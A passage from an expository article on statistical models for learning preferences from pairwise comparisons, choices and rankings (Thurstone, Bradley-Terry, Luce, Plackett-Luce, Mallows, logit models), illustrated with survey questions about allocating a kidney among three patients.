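# Learning preferences from pairs and rankings: methods for more than two alternatives, and their use on moral choices

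## What pairs, choices and rankings tell us about a preference

A stated preference is what a person says, when asked, that they would choose or prefer. Economists contrast it with revealed preference, which they infer from what people do. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, uses evidence of either kind to build a model that predicts which options a person would put first. *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2019) explains that preference learning usually starts from comparisons between options, whereas most machine learning starts from examples labelled with the correct answer.

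Surveys of stated preference are useful where there is no behaviour to observe. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* explains to British officials how to use them to value non-monetary costs and benefits. Ofwat (2023), the water regulator for England and Wales, points out that hypothetical scenarios let a survey cover changes that have not happened yet, but also limit what the answers can show. A respondent who decides which hypothetical patient receives a kidney, for example, loses nothing by answering carelessly.

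Kidneys are a good case to think with, because the choice is real even if the survey is not. A donated kidney often suits more than one patient. The patient who gets it typically gains decades of life, write Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and a patient who does not may die waiting. Take three patients and one kidney:

| Patient | Age | Dependants | Years waiting |
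|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 6 |

These three patients are invented, but researchers have asked the public about very similar ones. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), 289 people chose between profiles that differed in characteristics such as age (30 or 70) and drinking habits. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) described patients by age, drinking and young dependants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used up to eight characteristics, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body rejects the organ. All of these surveys showed two patients at a time; the example here adds a third, Patient C.

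### Why ask people to compare

Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)*, give several reasons not to measure preferences by asking people to mark each option out of ten. Respondents can mark one option highly without marking another down, so they tend to call everything important and the marks bunch together. They also shift their marks towards what they think society approves of. Saying how much they prefer something is harder than saying which option they prefer, and nobody knows whether one person's 8 means the same as another's. *Stated Preference Research in Otolaryngology*, a review of surveys in ear, nose and throat medicine, likewise holds that picking a best and a worst option works better than marking each from 0 to 10.

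*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports on seven tasks run on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people gave a number for each item, while the others saw items in pairs and said which had the larger value. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets. When people judged the areas of circles, 6% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 18% of the converted ones. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. This is surprising because any two scores can be turned into a comparison, so scores ought to contain at least as much information. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by first scoring each of them.

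It is unclear how far this carries over to a kidney survey, which has no known correct answers to check responses against, as the circle task did. Two of the seven tasks also lacked correct answers (rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of search results), and these come closest to preference. For these tasks the researchers could only measure how often people disagreed with each other, and the gap between the methods shrank. Disagreement was 29% with comparisons and 31% with ratings for taglines, and 22% and 27% for relevance. Some of it may reflect real differences in taste. Comparing was also faster in every task (98 seconds against 181 for the circles), but those times cover the whole task, and people who saw the items in pairs may have had fewer answers to give. The evidence therefore favours comparison, but by less than the main figures suggest.

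A comparison also gives only one bit of information, yes or no, while a mark from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. In the models that Shah and colleagues analyse, squared error falls at the same rate with the number of answers for both kinds of question. Comparisons therefore give the smaller error only if each one is reliable enough to make up for carrying less information.

A choice of A over B does not record the strength of the preference, so it looks the same whether the respondent agonised or found it obvious. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) criticise how developers train language models for this reason, since correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake both count as one win. They prove that no method that uses only such wins can always find the best model, because the wins do not show how much one improvement is worth against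 another. They propose asking annotators how much money an improvement is worth, which their annotators reported took only roughly 6 to 10% longer. It is hard to imagine asking that question about patients A and B.

Comparisons can mislead in other ways. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), on language models as judges of text, lists a bias towards longer answers or those in a certain position, circular preferences, and verdicts that change with the other options on offer.

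### One opinion, six records

Suppose a respondent would put A first, B close behind and C well back. What ends up in the data depends on the question.

| Question | Answer on file | Comparisons settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair: A or B? | A | A over B | Everything about C |
| Pick the best | A | A over B, A over C | B against C |
| Pick best and worst | A best, C worst | All three | How far apart they are |
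| Full ranking | A, B, C | All three | How far apart they are |
| Partial ranking: name the top two | A and B, in no order | A over C, B over C | A against B |
| Rating out of ten | 9, 8, 3 | All three, and the gaps if the marks mean anything | Whether others use the marks alike |

A set of k alternatives contains k(k−1)/2 pairs. Picking the best settles k−1 of them, and also picking the worst brings the total to 2k−3. With three patients, picking the best and worst settles every pair, just as a full ranking would, but with more patients it settles fewer pairs than a ranking. With ten patients, the best alone settles 9 of the 45 pairs, and the best and worst together settle 17. Naming the top three of the ten without ordering them settles 21.

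All of these formats are in use. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, found 53 health studies from the previous ten years that asked respondents to pick a best and a worst option. They note that a surveyor can get a complete ranking by removing those two and asking again about the rest. *SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset of ranked preferences, contains single top choices, unordered top twos and top threes, and complete rankings. The table leaves out "indifference" methods, which *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis*, the protocol for a review of patient surveys, lists beside choice, ranking and rating. In one of these, a respondent compares life in poor health with a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent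 cannot choose between them.

The number of possible orders grows much faster than the number of pairs. There are 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to rank three patients, and 3,628,800 ways to rank ten. A full ranking picks out one of these orders, so it can hold much more information than a yes-or-no answer.

But answers to pair questions can form a circle, which a ranking cannot record. Three pair questions about A, B and C have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of answers. Six match the six possible orders, and the other two are circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Rankings therefore look consistent in this respect whether or not the respondents' opinions are.

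A long list has too many pairs for one person to compare them all. In *Simple Surveys* (2019), a comparison of survey formats, each respondent in the pairwise group answered 100 questions about 100 items, covering about 2% of the 4,950 possible pairs. Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues warn that ranking is also hard work for respondents, and that the middle places of a long list are unreliable.

### From answers to scores

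Describing patients by their features, instead of treating each one as just a name, avoids this problem. A feature is a measurable characteristic of an alternative, such as age, number of dependants or years waiting. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues used five features with four to six possible values each, which gives 2,880 different patients and over four million pairs. A participant who attended every session answered 600 questions.

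A scoring function turns a patient's features into one number, the score, and patients with higher scores tend to be preferred. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, which Keswani and colleagues use. Suppose a respondent's weights are one point for each dependant, half a point for each year waiting, and minus one point for each ten years of age. Then A scores 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, B scores −1.5 and C scores −3, so the order is A, B, C. Negative scores have no special meaning, because adding ten points to every score would leave every comparison unchanged. A second respondent might ignore age and give one point for each dependant and one for each year waiting. A then scores 3, B scores 5 and C scores 6, so the order is reversed even though the two respondents agree on every fact about the patients.

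Once a model has the three weights, it can rank patients whom the respondent has never seen. Kliegr and colleagues contrast learning a scoring function like this with learning a preference relation, a rule for deciding which of two alternatives is better. They say a scoring function is often easier to apply, because sorting by a single number can never produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Using one also assumes that the person's judgements contain no cycles, which is a strong assumption if they do.

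The weights have to be estimated from people's answers, and people don't always answer the same question the same way. Suppose someone is asked "A or B?" four times and answers A, A, B, A. If their chance of saying A were 0.5 each time, the probability of those answers in that order would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.063. With a chance of 0.75 it would be 0.105, and with 0.9 it would be 0.073. The likelihood of an assumed value is the probability of the observed answers if that value were correct. Maximum likelihood means choosing the value with the highest likelihood, which here is 0.75.

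Keswani and colleagues relate chances to scores using the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals A's score minus B's. Odds of three to one therefore mean that A's score is about 1.1 points higher. With many different pairs, the computer searches over the weights instead of a single chance, but it still maximises the same quantity.

The method fails for some sets of answers. If the respondent had chosen A all four times, the best-fitting chance of choosing A would be 1 and the gap in scores would be infinite. Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues describe a related problem with respondents who always pick whichever option is better on one feature. If someone always chooses the younger patient, their answers don't show how they would weigh a dependant against a year of waiting.

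### Three tasks that look like one

If three out of four answers are A, the four answers might come from one person who wavers, or from four people with fixed preferences, one of whom disagrees with the rest. The calculation gives a gap of 1.1 points in both cases, and whether that gap is useful depends on what the score is for.

One task is to recover a single person's true ranking of the alternatives. The aim is then to average out the noise in that person's answers, and other people's answers serve only as a hint about the ranking. Boerstler and colleagues work mostly at this level. They measure how steady each participant is and don't address the steadiness of the group's combined judgement.

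A model can predict people's answers to new questions well without capturing the reasons behind them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation decisions, almost all participants brought up age without prompting, and many of them used it as a stand-in for life expectancy. Others worried that favouring the young was discrimination. A model that puts a large weight on age would predict the first group's answers well as long as the younger patient also has the longer life expectancy. But if the choice is between a frail patient of 40 and a robust one of 60, the model may choose the younger patient when those people would choose the older one.

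Even perfect knowledge of every individual's preferences does not determine what a group should choose. Suppose two respondents rank three patients A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and a fifth ranks them B, A, C. If they name only their first choice, A and C get two votes each and B comes last with one. If they compare the patients in pairs, B beats both A and C by three to two. The respondents' opinions are the same in both cases, so someone still has to decide which result counts as the group's choice, and fitting a better model won't resolve that. Stanford's teaching materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore treat aggregation as a separate stage, after asking and learning and before any decision to follow or override the result. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem by stating that they want to satisfy only the developer's preference, which a hospital could hardly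 do.

Work on these methods since the 1920s raises two questions. The first is what we gain by asking about more than two alternatives, since each extra patient gives the respondent more to read and weigh. The five respondents show that the gain can be large when studying a group. It is less obvious when estimating one person's weights, because enough well-chosen pairs might work just as well. The second question is whether methods developed around products and web pages suit moral choices. A shopper who trades price against quality behaves much as a weighted sum assumes, but someone who thinks the longest-waiting patient must always come first, or who refuses to choose between A and B, may not have preferences that such a sum can represent.

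## 1927 to 1975: from a model of pairs to a model of whole rankings

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the first of these models for things like handwriting, where one specimen can be plainly better than another but no instrument measures by how much. An observer who compares the same two specimens twice may give different answers, so the impression a specimen makes can't be fixed. Thurstone gave each specimen an average position on a scale and let the impression fluctuate around it. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. Economists later used the name "random utility model" for models of this kind, in which each alternative's score has a random part and the respondent picks the alternative with the highest score at the time.

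Thurstone's law for two specimens is

S1 − S2 = x12 × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

The left side is the distance between the two average positions. The value x12 is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the share of comparisons specimen 1 won (0.43 for a share of two thirds). The two σs measure how widely each impression fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. Thurstone reasoned that a generous mood makes both specimens look better, which raises r, while a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which lowers r.

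If every pair has its own r, each new comparison adds one equation and one more unknown, so the scale can't be solved for. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, with more and more simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, r is zero and all the σs are equal, and the law becomes S1 − S2 = 1.41 × x12, measured in units of σ. If people choose patient A over patient B two times in three, the patients are 1.41 × 0.43 = 0.61 units apart. Thurstone warned against assuming equal σs without a test, and expected the slightly more general Case IV to be the most useful. According to Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, Case V became the most used.

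Thurstone also extended the law from one observer to a group, in which each judge compares each pair once or ranks all the specimens. He wrote that this works only if the group isn't "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. The disagreement about age in the kidney interviews seems to be that kind of split.

### Chess players and experimental treatments

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had a different problem at almost the same time (his paper dates from 1928 or 1929, depending on who cites it). In some chess tournaments the players do not all meet equally often, so counting wins favours whoever had weak opponents. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, explains that Zermelo gave each player a positive number for strength, here written w, and assumed that

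P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Suppose patients A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/6, or 2/3, as does B against C, and A beats C with probability 4/5. Weights of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the ratios matter.

Zermelo fitted the strengths by maximum likelihood and tried this on the New York tournament of 1924. He also proved that when everyone plays everyone equally often, the strengths rank the players in the same order as their wins, provided that no group of players won every game against the others. So the model is mainly useful when some pairs meet more often than others, as they do in most surveys that show each respondent a few random pairs.

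Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who wanted to compare experimental treatments, published the same formula in 1952 without citing Zermelo. The model is now named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to look at differences between the logarithms of the weights. Those logarithms are the scores described in the previous section.

Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model are very hard to tell apart using paired comparisons. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 80.5%.

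Both models put the alternatives on a single line, which implies what psychologists call stochastic transitivity. In the weak version, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The strong version adds that A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The chances above (2/3, 2/3 and 4/5) satisfy both versions.

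One person's answers can still go in a circle by accident. If someone answers the three pair questions independently with these chances, this happens about 18% of the time (8 in 45), so a single circle is weak evidence against a scoring function. A circle in the majorities of a large group is stronger evidence. Suppose a third of people rank the patients A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The Bradley-Terry model fits these majorities best by giving all three patients the same weight, which predicts an even split on every pair.

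### Picking one from three

Neither formula covers a respondent who picks the best of three patients. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, filled the gap in 1959 with a rule about choices that anyone can observe, and left out the fluctuating impressions. His choice axiom requires the odds of choosing A over B to be the same whatever else is on offer. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. As long as every alternative has some chance of being picked, the axiom leads to a single formula:

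P(A is picked from a set) = w(A) / (the sum of all the weights in the set)

When the choice is among all three patients, A has a 4/7 chance of being chosen, B 2/7 and C 1/7. Without C, A's chance is 4/6 and B's is 2/6. The odds of A against B are two to one in both cases.

Thurstone's mechanism also produces Luce's rule if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley. In a Gumbel distribution, the chance that the noise falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)), and the curve looks like a normal curve skewed a little to one side.

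In the proof, each patient has a score v = ln w, and adding Gumbel noise gives a noisy score U. The time T = e^(−U) is shortest for the patient with the highest noisy score. T is longer than t whenever the noise is below −ln t − v, which by the Gumbel formula has probability exp(−wt). An alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of w, has the same probability of not having rung by time t. The choice is therefore equivalent to a race between three clocks with rates of 4, 2 and 1. Their combined rate is 7, so A's clock, with a rate of 4, rings first with probability 4/7.

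If the noise is normal, the difference between two independent noisy scores is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41) times σ. The chance that A beats B is then the area under the standard normal curve to the left of (S1 − S2)/(1.41σ). This is Thurstone's Case V equation, solved for the probability rather than the difference in scores.

The models' predictions begin to differ when people choose among three patients. If we set the normal scores so that A beats B and B beats C two times in three, A comes out best of the three about 59% of the time, against 57% under Luce's rule. Yellott proved that several shapes of noise reproduce the Bradley-Terry model exactly when people only compare pairs, so pair questions can't distinguish them, however many we ask. When people also choose from triples, only Gumbel noise matches Luce's rule.

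Yellott proved in 1980 that full rankings don't help with this problem, even though three patients have six possible orders and only three possible winners. If two models of Thurstone's type predict the same choices from every subset of n alternatives, they also predict the same rankings of all n. The result does not extend to random utility models in general, and Yellott gives an example of two that predict the same choices but different rankings.

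### Six orders

To get from choices to rankings, Luce assumed that people rank by choosing repeatedly: they pick the best, then the best of what is left, and so on. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, call this his Ranking Postulate, and note that together with the choice axiom it implies the Plackett-Luce model. For three patients,

P(A, B, C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C))

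With weights of 4, 2 and 1, that is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The other five orders work the same way.

| Order | Calculation | Probability | In 105ths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 2/21 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 1/21 | 5 |

The last column adds up to 105, so the probabilities sum to 1. A is above B in three of the orders, which have probabilities of 40/105, 20/105 and 10/105. These add up to 70/105, or 2/3, as in the Bradley-Terry model, because whether A's clock rings before B's does not depend on C's clock. The clocks also explain the second step of the ranking. The time a clock has already run does not affect how much longer it will take to ring, so once A's has rung, the chance that B's rings before C's is the same as it was at the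 start.

The model is also named after the statistician Robin Plackett. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, wanted probabilities for every possible order of r objects, and applied his results to election votes and other data. He allowed for up to r! − 1 parameters, which is enough to fit any pattern of rankings. The model now called Plackett-Luce is only the first stage of his system. With three patients, it uses two of five possible free parameters (the ratios between the weights), and with ten, it uses 9 of 3,628,799. It needs so few parameters because it assumes that almost everything else about the rankings follows from the weights.

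### Starting from the bottom

A respondent could instead set aside the worst patient first, then the worse of the remaining two. Suppose the probability of setting a patient aside is proportional to the patient's inverse weight: 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C. The pair probabilities all stay the same. Between A and B, for example, the respondent sets B aside two times in three, so A still beats B with probability 2/3.

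The probabilities of whole rankings do change. To produce the order A, C, B from the bottom, the respondent first picks B as the worst (probability 2/7) and then C as the worse of the remaining two (4/5), which gives 8/35, or 0.229. From the top, the same order had a probability of 4/21, or 0.190. Two people could therefore have the same probabilities for every pair but different probabilities for whole rankings, because one starts with the best patient and the other with the worst.

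Yellott traces the puzzle to a theorem that Block and Marschak published in 1960. The theorem concerns three assumptions: that choices and rankings come from one random utility model, that people rank by a series of independent choices, and that the direction of ranking makes no difference. All three can hold together only if the respondent is indifferent between all the alternatives. With three patients, an order has the same probability in both directions only if the weight of the first patient times the weight of the last equals the square of the middle one. This is true for the order A, B, C, since 4 × 1 = 2², but not for A, C, B, since 4 × 2 is not 1². It can be true for every order only if the weights are equal.

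This happens because the Gumbel distribution is skewed, so reversing the scale changes its shape. Thurstone's Case V uses normal noise, which is symmetrical, so it gives the same rankings in either direction.

Yellott searched by computer and found that with three alternatives the gap never exceeds 0.05, which he thought practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That was a fair judgement in 1980, but an online survey can now recruit enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in this example from the share of A, C, B answers alone, a survey would need about 1,800 people ranking in each direction. Most researchers who want only the overall order of three alternatives could safely ignore the gap, but they should at least give every respondent the same instructions.

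### Distance from a central order

Colin Mallows proposed a model in 1957 that uses no scores. Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, describe it as a tractable variant of models that build a ranking out of preferences between pairs. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. A respondent judges the three pairs separately, gets each one right with probability 2/3, and starts again if the answers form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. All three answers are right 8 times in 27, and they form a circle 6 times in 27. Leaving out the circles, the order A, B, C has probability 8/21. The probability of any other order is 8/21 halved once for each pair it puts in the wrong order.

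The general formula, as Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, write it, is

P(ranking) = exp(−(α/n) × d) / Z

Here n is the number of alternatives and d is the distance between the ranking and a central, or consensus, order. α controls how tightly the rankings cluster round the centre, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, which statisticians call the Kendall distance. The probability of A, B, C happens to match the Plackett-Luce one, so it's easy to compare the models (all in 105ths):

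| Order | Plackett-Luce, from the top | The same weights, from the bottom | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the central order is A, B, C, the Mallows model gives A, C, B and B, A, C the same probability because each has one pair in the wrong order. It cannot represent A being far ahead while B and C are close. With weights of 100, 2 and 1, the Plackett-Luce model puts A first 97% of the time but still has C above B in one ranking out of three. It can also calculate the weights from features such as age and dependants, and so rank new patients, whereas the basic Mallows model covers only the patients in its central order.

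The Mallows model instead allows a choice of distance. The footrule distance adds up how many places each patient has moved. From A, B, C to the complete reversal C, B, A, the patients move two, zero and two places, so the distance is four. The order C, A, B is also four away (one, one and two). The Kendall distance is two for C, A, B and three for the complete reversal. Vitelli and colleagues point out that Z has a simple formula for the Kendall distance but takes a great deal of computation for the footrule, and that most earlier work therefore used the Kendall distance. They approximate Z for the footrule by random sampling.

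### The second bus

Luce's rule and the Plackett-Luce model both depend on IIA, and there is a good argument for something close to it. If someone is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, the chance that they take coffee should presumably stay the same if they are offered five identical servings of each instead. Yellott showed that if this holds for any number of copies, the noise in Thurstone's model has to be Gumbel, and Luce's rule follows.

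Luce's rule gives implausible results when only one of the options is duplicated. The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960 with a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. If a listener offered any two of the three recordings is equally likely to choose either, Luce's rule gives all three the same weight. Debussy's share then drops from a half to a third just because a second recording of the symphony is available.

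*The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) gives the better-known version with buses. A traveller takes the car half the time, a red bus a quarter of the time and a blue bus a quarter of the time. The buses differ only in colour. If the blue bus stops running, the model keeps the odds of the car against the red bus at two to one, so it predicts that the traveller will drive two thirds of the time. But someone who used to take the blue bus would surely take the red one instead.

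Luce warned that a reliable test of his axiom on real choices would need very large samples, because it compares ratios of probabilities, which are hard to estimate when the probabilities are small. *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (2016) tested IIA on several datasets, including choices of restaurants, music and transport, and counted how often it failed. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) found departures from IIA in how people travel in San Francisco. If IIA were true there, the chance of seeing departures at least that large would be about one in ten million.

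Such a small probability shows that IIA is false, but not that the error is large enough to matter. The researchers therefore also held back 20% of the data, and Luce's rule predicted it less well than models that let the other options affect the choice. They also used an odd-one-out task. Given two mountains and a beach, people should choose the beach, and given two beaches and a mountain, the mountain. IIA is bound to fail in such a task, so the evidence against it in ordinary choices comes from the transport result.

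*Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (Ragain and Ugander, 2016) introduced a model that does not require Luce's axiom, stochastic transitivity, or regularity (the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular). The model still keeps the principle behind the coffee example, and it predicted choices significantly better than Luce's rule.

The usual repair is the nested logit model, which puts similar alternatives in groups called nests. The traveller first chooses between car and bus, and then between the buses. According to *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020), Ben-Akiva introduced the model in 1973 for travel and McFadden extended it in 1978 to the choice of where to live. A nest has a combined weight of (the sum of w^(1/λ))^λ, where w is the weight of each alternative in it and λ lies between 0 and 1. If the car and each bus have a weight of 1, the buses together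 weigh 2 when λ is 1, and the car gets a third of the trips, as under Luce's rule. When λ is 0.5, the buses together weigh 1.41 and the car gets 41%. As λ approaches 0, the two buses count as one and the car gets half.

The analyst has to decide which alternatives go in which nest, and *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* warns that the results depend on that decision. An analyst studying cars, for example, could group them by brand or by body type. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) proposes inferring the nests from people's choices. Any grouping implies that IIA should hold between some alternatives and may fail between others, so the analyst can measure the failures and pick the grouping that fits them best. This works only if people have chosen from many different sets of options.

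The other repair, the correlated probit model, goes back to Thurstone's r. Its noise is normal, as in Thurstone's model, but the noise in similar alternatives can rise and fall together. If the car and the two buses have equal average scores and the noise in the two buses has a correlation of 0.9, the car gets about 45% of the trips. Researchers don't have to group the alternatives into nests, but ten alternatives have 45 correlations between them, and the probabilities have no simple formula. Until 1999, when a sampling method made the calculation practical, researchers rarely used such models for rankings of more than four options. As Thurstone had already seen, pair comparisons can't supply a separate correlation for every pair, so estimating the correlations takes choices or rankings from larger sets.

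### What a ranking has in common with survival times

The race between clocks reappears in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, where Nagpal (2025) points out that the Plackett-Luce formula also appears in David Cox's proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians have used since 1972. Cox's model deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among the people who have not had it yet. Cox assumed that a person's features multiply the hazard by the same factor at every moment, so if one patient's hazard is double another's on the first day, it is still double a year later.

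The clocks' rates no longer have to be constant. They can all speed up or slow down together, and the order A, B, C will still come up 8 times in 21, as long as A's rate is always twice B's and four times C's.

The paper does not mention one problem with the comparison. Nagpal treats the hidden quantity as a utility, where higher is better. In Cox's formula, the person with the largest weight tends to have the event first, and so gets the lowest value. The two formulas match if the quantity is like a finishing time, where lower is better. If higher is better, Cox's assumption leads to the version that builds the ranking from the bottom up.

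In either direction, the assumption rules out an alternative that some people love and others hate. If A tends to score better than B at one end of the scale, it must also do so at the other end. Nagpal therefore expects the model to misjudge preferences on polarising subjects, but reports no experiments.

Sometimes no set of weights fits both people's first choices and their pair comparisons. Suppose a large population splits as the five respondents in the kidney example did: two fifths rank the patients A, B, C, two fifths C, B, A, and one fifth B, A, C. A comes first for 40% of people and B for 20%. Weights that fit these first choices give A twice the weight of B, which implies that two thirds of people prefer A to B. But 60% prefer B to A. Asking more people the same questions would not remove this mismatch.

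## From the 1970s: surveys that ask people to rank, and how reliable the answers are

Luce's rule starts from the weights of the alternatives and leaves open where the weights come from. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden published the conditional logit model, which calculates them from features such as price or age. Each feature has a coefficient, the weighted sum of the features is the alternative's score v, and

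P(A is picked from a set) = exp(v(A)) / (the sum of exp(v) for every alternative in the set)

In the kidney example, the first respondent's weights gave patients A, B and C scores of −0.5, −1.5 and −3. The exponentials are 0.61, 0.22 and 0.05, so A is the first choice with probability 0.69, B with 0.25 and C with 0.06.

The respondent's own features can't go into the score by themselves. A respondent's age, for example, would add the same amount to all three patients' scores and cancel out. It can affect the ranking only by changing a coefficient, as when older respondents care less about a patient's age.

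Beggs, Cardell and Hausman extended the model to rankings in 1981 and called it the rank-ordered logit. Marketing researchers, including Chapman and Staelin (1982), arrived at it separately and called it the exploded logit, because it breaks a ranking into a series of choices, each made from the alternatives that remain. The model is the Plackett-Luce formula with McFadden's scores in it. The probability of the order A, B, C is the probability of choosing A from all three (0.69) times the probability of choosing B over C (0.82), which is 0.56.

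Beggs and colleagues studied demand for electric cars when hardly anyone could buy one. According to *Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, they surveyed households with several cars and driving habits that suited an electric one, but still found that electric cars would have a low market share. Limited range was the main worry.

Rankings appealed to researchers because each respondent supplies more information than by picking only the best alternative. In *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, Yan and Yoo (2014) simulated people who answer exactly as the model assumes. The coefficients estimated from 100 people who ranked five alternatives were about as precise as those from 300 people who only picked the best.

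*Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) is an early use of rankings to study a moral question. It analysed a postal survey in which 475 physicians ranked eight kinds of life support by how likely they would be to withdraw each. Overall, they were most likely to withdraw blood products and least likely to withdraw intravenous fluids. The odds of preferring to withdraw blood products rather than antibiotics were 2.69 to one. The researchers then modelled the rankings using six features of the treatments, scored by 23 lung specialists, in place of the treatments' names. The physicians tended to prefer to withdraw treatments that were scarce, expensive or invasive, and those whose withdrawal brings death quickly.

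### Are the lower ranks noisier?

If the exploded logit is right, leaving out the lower ranks makes the coefficients less precise but doesn't bias them. But Chapman and Staelin found that the coefficients changed with the number of ranks they used. Hausman and Ruud (1987) noticed in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* that the coefficients often shrank towards zero as each lower rank was added.

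Coefficients that shrink from rank to rank look like a sign of growing noise, because the model measures scores in units of noise. Suppose a respondent is twice as noisy when choosing between B and C as when picking the best of three. The gap of 1.5 points between B and C then counts as 0.75, and the chance of putting B above C falls from 82% to 68%. Hausman and Ruud gave every rank after the first its own scale factor, which multiplies all the coefficients for that rank, so a factor of 0.5 means twice the noise. Later studies often found that these factors fell from rank to rank, and economists usually concluded that people find it harder to order the options they like less.

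Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992) considered whether people decide differently as they go down the list. Yan and Yoo cite that paper among the studies in which the constants for particular alternatives sometimes grew while the other coefficients shrank. A single scale factor can't produce that result, since it changes every coefficient in the same proportion.

In the life-support survey, Allison and Christakis compared the top four ranks with the rest. The two halves implied different scores, mainly because antibiotics moved up relative to the other treatments in the later ranks. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 surveys. Yet the later ranks were hardly noisier, as the standard deviation of the eight scores fell only from 0.81 to 0.77. Allison and Christakis saw little danger in keeping all the ranks and warned that dropping the later ones could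 waste a lot of information.

They also point out that differences between people can make early and late ranks disagree even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose half the respondents have weights of 4, 2 and 1 for patients A, B and C, and the other half have 1, 2 and 4. C gets more first choices than B (5 in 14, against 4 in 14). But four fifths of the people who put A first belong to the first half, so 60% of everyone who put A first ranks B above C. A single set of weights can't fit both results.

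Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012) let respondents differ in how far down they can rank. Their model allows for people who can rank everything, people who know only their first choice and order the rest at random, and groups in between. It estimates the size of each group together with the coefficients. For someone who knows only the first choice, the order A, B, C has probability 0.69 × 1/2 = 0.35, compared with 0.56 for someone who can rank everything. Researchers can therefore use the lower ranks even if some people guessed.

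### Careful respondents who look careless

Yoo (2012) proposed a different explanation in *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data*, and Yan and Yoo developed it two years later. They showed that perfectly careful respondents can produce the same decline if their noise doesn't follow a Gumbel distribution.

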